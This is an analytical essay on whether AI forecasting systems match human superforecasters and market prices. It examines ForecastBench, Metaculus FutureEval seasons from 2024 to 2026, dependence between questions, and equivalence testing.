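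Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own baseline models did better with prices, typically scoring 68.1 on the market index when the prompt included the price and 51.5 when it did not. Submitting the price itself would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters had the same prices, and some cited them in their written reasoning, so access to prices does not by itself make the comparison unfair.

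Copying the market price reduces the evidence about a forecaster's skill. An anonymous submission called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. On those questions its score is almost the same as the market's regardless of the outcome, so only the other third can show whether it adds anything to the market price.

As better evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test comparing an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers only about 14 decisions, all within one interest-rate cycle. That is too few to show that the AI has no advantage over the market. Good Judgment also cites the superforecasters' confidence in a September 2025 rate cut in their favour, but for the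 same reason this is weak evidence that they will beat the market at later meetings.

### Forecasters against the market price

Dominus tested whether any ForecastBench entry beats the market, a different question from the institute's. The test covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. For each entry, Dominus resampled individual questions 2,000 times to calculate a 95% interval for its average adjusted score. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, 442 entries were worse than the market and none were better.

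Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters were shown, but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the benchmark, and with enough questions it would count as significantly worse. In the published indices, 239 of 273 leaderboard entries are at or below the level of the newer price, and 204 are at or below that of the older one.

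The 442 failures are also not independent, because the entries share outcomes and many are versions of the same models. Still, the conclusion that most entries do worse than the market is unlikely to depend on a few events, since the data come from 33 rounds over two years.

The finding that no entry was better than the market depends partly on how Dominus applied the correction. Dominus corrected claims of "better" and "worse" separately, so the first entry accepted as better would need a p-value below about 0.0001. A single correction covering both directions would raise the cut-off to about 0.04 (recalculated), because hundreds of entries are clearly worse than the market. Two entries would then probably count as better. But Benjamini–Hochberg limits only the overall share of false claims, and two false claims of beating the market would barely change that share among more than 400 correct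 claims of losing to it. Separate corrections are therefore better for testing whether any entry beats the market.

The two entries are Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Without any correction for multiple tests, both are ahead of the market:

| Entry | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value | Tipping point (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 | 1.6 |
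| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 | 1.05 |

The tipping points use half the width of each interval. Because the intervals are slightly lopsided, using only the side nearer zero gives 1.8 for Cassi and 1.2 for the superforecasters. With either method, a little dependence between questions would be enough to make the results non-significant. If the superforecasters' 57 questions came in groups of five, a correlation of 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the method, would make their lead non-significant. For Cassi, it would take a correlation of 0.15 to 0.20.

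Both leads would be larger against the older price. If the average difference of 0.0076 between the two prices held for these questions and added no noise, the tipping points would be about 2.9 for Cassi and 2.2 for the superforecasters (recalculated). The newer price is the stricter standard, and it is reasonable for AI systems that can look up prices just before they submit.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are a fair test because other people had already named both entries. This argument holds for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose as a benchmark before the round, but it is weaker for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system in July because it ranked high on market questions, and the August test probably reused most of the same resolved questions. Cassi's lead may therefore be partly due to the same luck that brought it to the institute's attention.

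A more recent comparison shows how one event can produce a lead over the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with Polymarket, but includes no AI system, on 16 races decided on the same day. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was not finished.

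About three-quarters of the superforecasters' lead comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan (recalculated). In each of these states they gave the Democrat a chance 9 to 11 points higher than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. If a national swing towards the Republicans had reversed those three results and changed nothing else, Polymarket would have led by about 0.021. In Alaska, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a lower chance than Polymarket did, so a Democratic loss there would have widened their lead. But because a national swing can affect all 16 races in the same election, they are close to a single test of who judged the national mood better.

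### FutureEval from 2024 to 2026

Metaculus's tournaments need no adjustment for question difficulty because bots and professionals answer the same questions in the same season. The scores below are the bot team's, so a negative number means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the professionals gave what happened a probability about 22% higher, on average, than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%.

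| Season | Score | 95% interval | Published p-value | Tipping point (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | | 1.15 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 | Not significant |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 (two-sided) | 2.8 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) | 5.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) | Not significant |
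| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 (recalculated) | 0.935 (two-sided) | Not significant |

Metaculus still used a weighted test in late 2024, so that season's interval, unlike the later ones, already allows for some dependence between questions. For Q2 2025, the rounded p-value that Metaculus reported would give a tipping point of 4.7, but the interval gives a more exact figure.

A correlation of 0.04 within groups of five questions would be enough to make the professionals' Q3 2024 win statistically insignificant. Their two wins in 2025 are much more secure. If the questions came in ten groups of about ten, the test would also need a larger critical value, and the tipping points would fall to about 2.1 in Q1 and 4.2 in Q2, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.13 and 0.35. Groups of ten that all depended on one driver are unlikely, because the professionals answered a small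 sample of the tournament's questions.

More than half of the bots' Q1 deficit came from multiple-choice questions, which made up about a quarter of the questions (recalculated). Wilson and Bash report average scores of −37.5 on 24 multiple-choice questions, −9.8 on 48 yes-or-no questions and −8.7 on 20 numeric ones. Multiple-choice questions were new that season, so the drop from −8.9 to −17.7 doesn't show that bots had become worse at the kind of question they faced in 2024.

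Treating each season as a single observation avoids any assumption about dependence within a season. The first four seasonal scores have a mean of −14.5 and a standard deviation of 5.2, and an ordinary t-test gives a 95% interval for the mean of about −22.8 to −6.1 (recalculated). The whole interval is below zero, so this analysis still supports the professionals' superiority up to mid-2025. The test assumes that the seasons are independent, although the 2024 US election could have affected two of them. The bot team also differed each season, and in Q4 2024 it consisted of a single bot.

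The bots' improvement since then is also well supported. The change from −20.03 to −1.25 has a standard error of about 4.7 and a tipping point of 4.1 (recalculated). Different questions or a different team of professionals could explain part of the change, but such a large shift probably reflects better bots. Wilson (2026) published the spring result in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Six weeks earlier, Good Judgment was still citing Metaculus for the claim that professionals led every quarterly competition by a large margin.

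The spring interval is less than half as wide as the Q2 2025 interval, although the two seasons had similar numbers of shared questions (99 and 93). The score differences varied less in spring, with a standard deviation of about 18 points instead of 42 (recalculated), which suggests that the two teams' forecasts had become more alike.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that AI and human forecasters are equally skilled. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer score and 0.784 for the change since spring. Each p-value implies a 95% interval of about six points either side of the summer score, compared with 3.6 points in spring. The summer result is therefore compatible with a larger deficit than the spring result is.

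The two teams may also get their scores in different ways even when the average is near zero. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. If the questions were independent, a lead on 64% of them would be significant, with a tipping point of about 1.9 (recalculated). The professionals were therefore probably still ahead on a typical question. How much the bots' large wins should count against this depends on whether they came from unrelated questions or from one or two surprises that affected several questions together.

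A near-equal score also does not describe bots in general. The top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 in spring, against −1.25 for the team of ten, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot on the spring leaderboard for individuals, but only four did so in summer. A few related questions could explain part of that change.

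### Testing for parity

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, takes the July claim of parity to mean that AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the same post, together with results from another Metaculus tournament, for the statement that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The ForecastBench evidence does not go that far.

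FutureEval's past results show why a non-significant gap is not parity. The professionals' lead in Q4 2024 was not statistically significant, so the bots had already reached parity if parity means being statistically indistinguishable. The bots then lost the next two seasons by 17.7 and 20.03 points. Correcting for dependence would produce more non-significant gaps. With an extra design effect of 1.2, Q3 2024 would also count as parity, and with one of 3, so would Q1 2025.

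Wider intervals make it harder to show that one forecaster is better, because that requires an interval that excludes zero. They also make it harder to show that two forecasters are equally good, because that requires an interval that excludes every difference large enough to matter. They only make it easier to say that the data show no significant difference.

An analyst can test the second kind of claim with an *equivalence test*. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant in practice. The analyst then usually runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against the hypothesis that the AI is worse by at least the margin and one against the hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin. If the tests reject both hypotheses, the analyst can claim equivalence within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval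 for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

No source gives a margin, so the table shows the smallest one each comparison could have met (recalculated). The last row is Cassi's adjusted market score minus the superforecasters', treating the two scores as independent because they come from different questions.

| Comparison | 90% interval | Smallest margin met | With a design effect of 2 |
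|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | −4.3 to 1.8 points | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | −5.6 to 5.0 points | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Cassi minus superforecasters, market questions | −0.025 to 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

These figures show what the data could support, but choosing a margin after seeing them would defeat the purpose of the test. Suppose Metaculus had announced a margin of five points in advance, or a difference of about 5% in the probability assigned to the actual outcome. The spring result would have met that margin if the questions were independent, but not with a design effect above about 1.5. The summer result would have missed it even if the questions were independent.

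A gap of 0.017 is a natural reference point for ForecastBench because Kučinskas and colleagues called that gap in early 2026 "substantial" and equated it with a little over a year of AI progress. Results on the market questions cannot establish equivalence within 0.017, because the interval includes a Cassi advantage of up to 0.025.

Someone who wants to replace human forecasters with AI may care only that the AI is not much worse. A *non-inferiority test* checks this with just one of the two tests. On market questions, Cassi would pass with a margin of 0.017, since the upper end of the 90% interval for the superforecasters' lead is 0.016. But a design effect of 1.14 would be enough to make Cassi fail. The calculation also doesn't adjust for Cassi having been selected as a top performer, and it excludes dataset questions.

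An organiser can work out beforehand how many questions an equivalence test needs. If two teams are equally good and their score differences vary as much as in spring 2026, a test with 80% power needs about 113 independent questions for a five-point margin and about 314 for a three-point margin (recalculated). A design effect of 2 doubles these numbers to 226 and 628. The professionals answered 99 questions that season.
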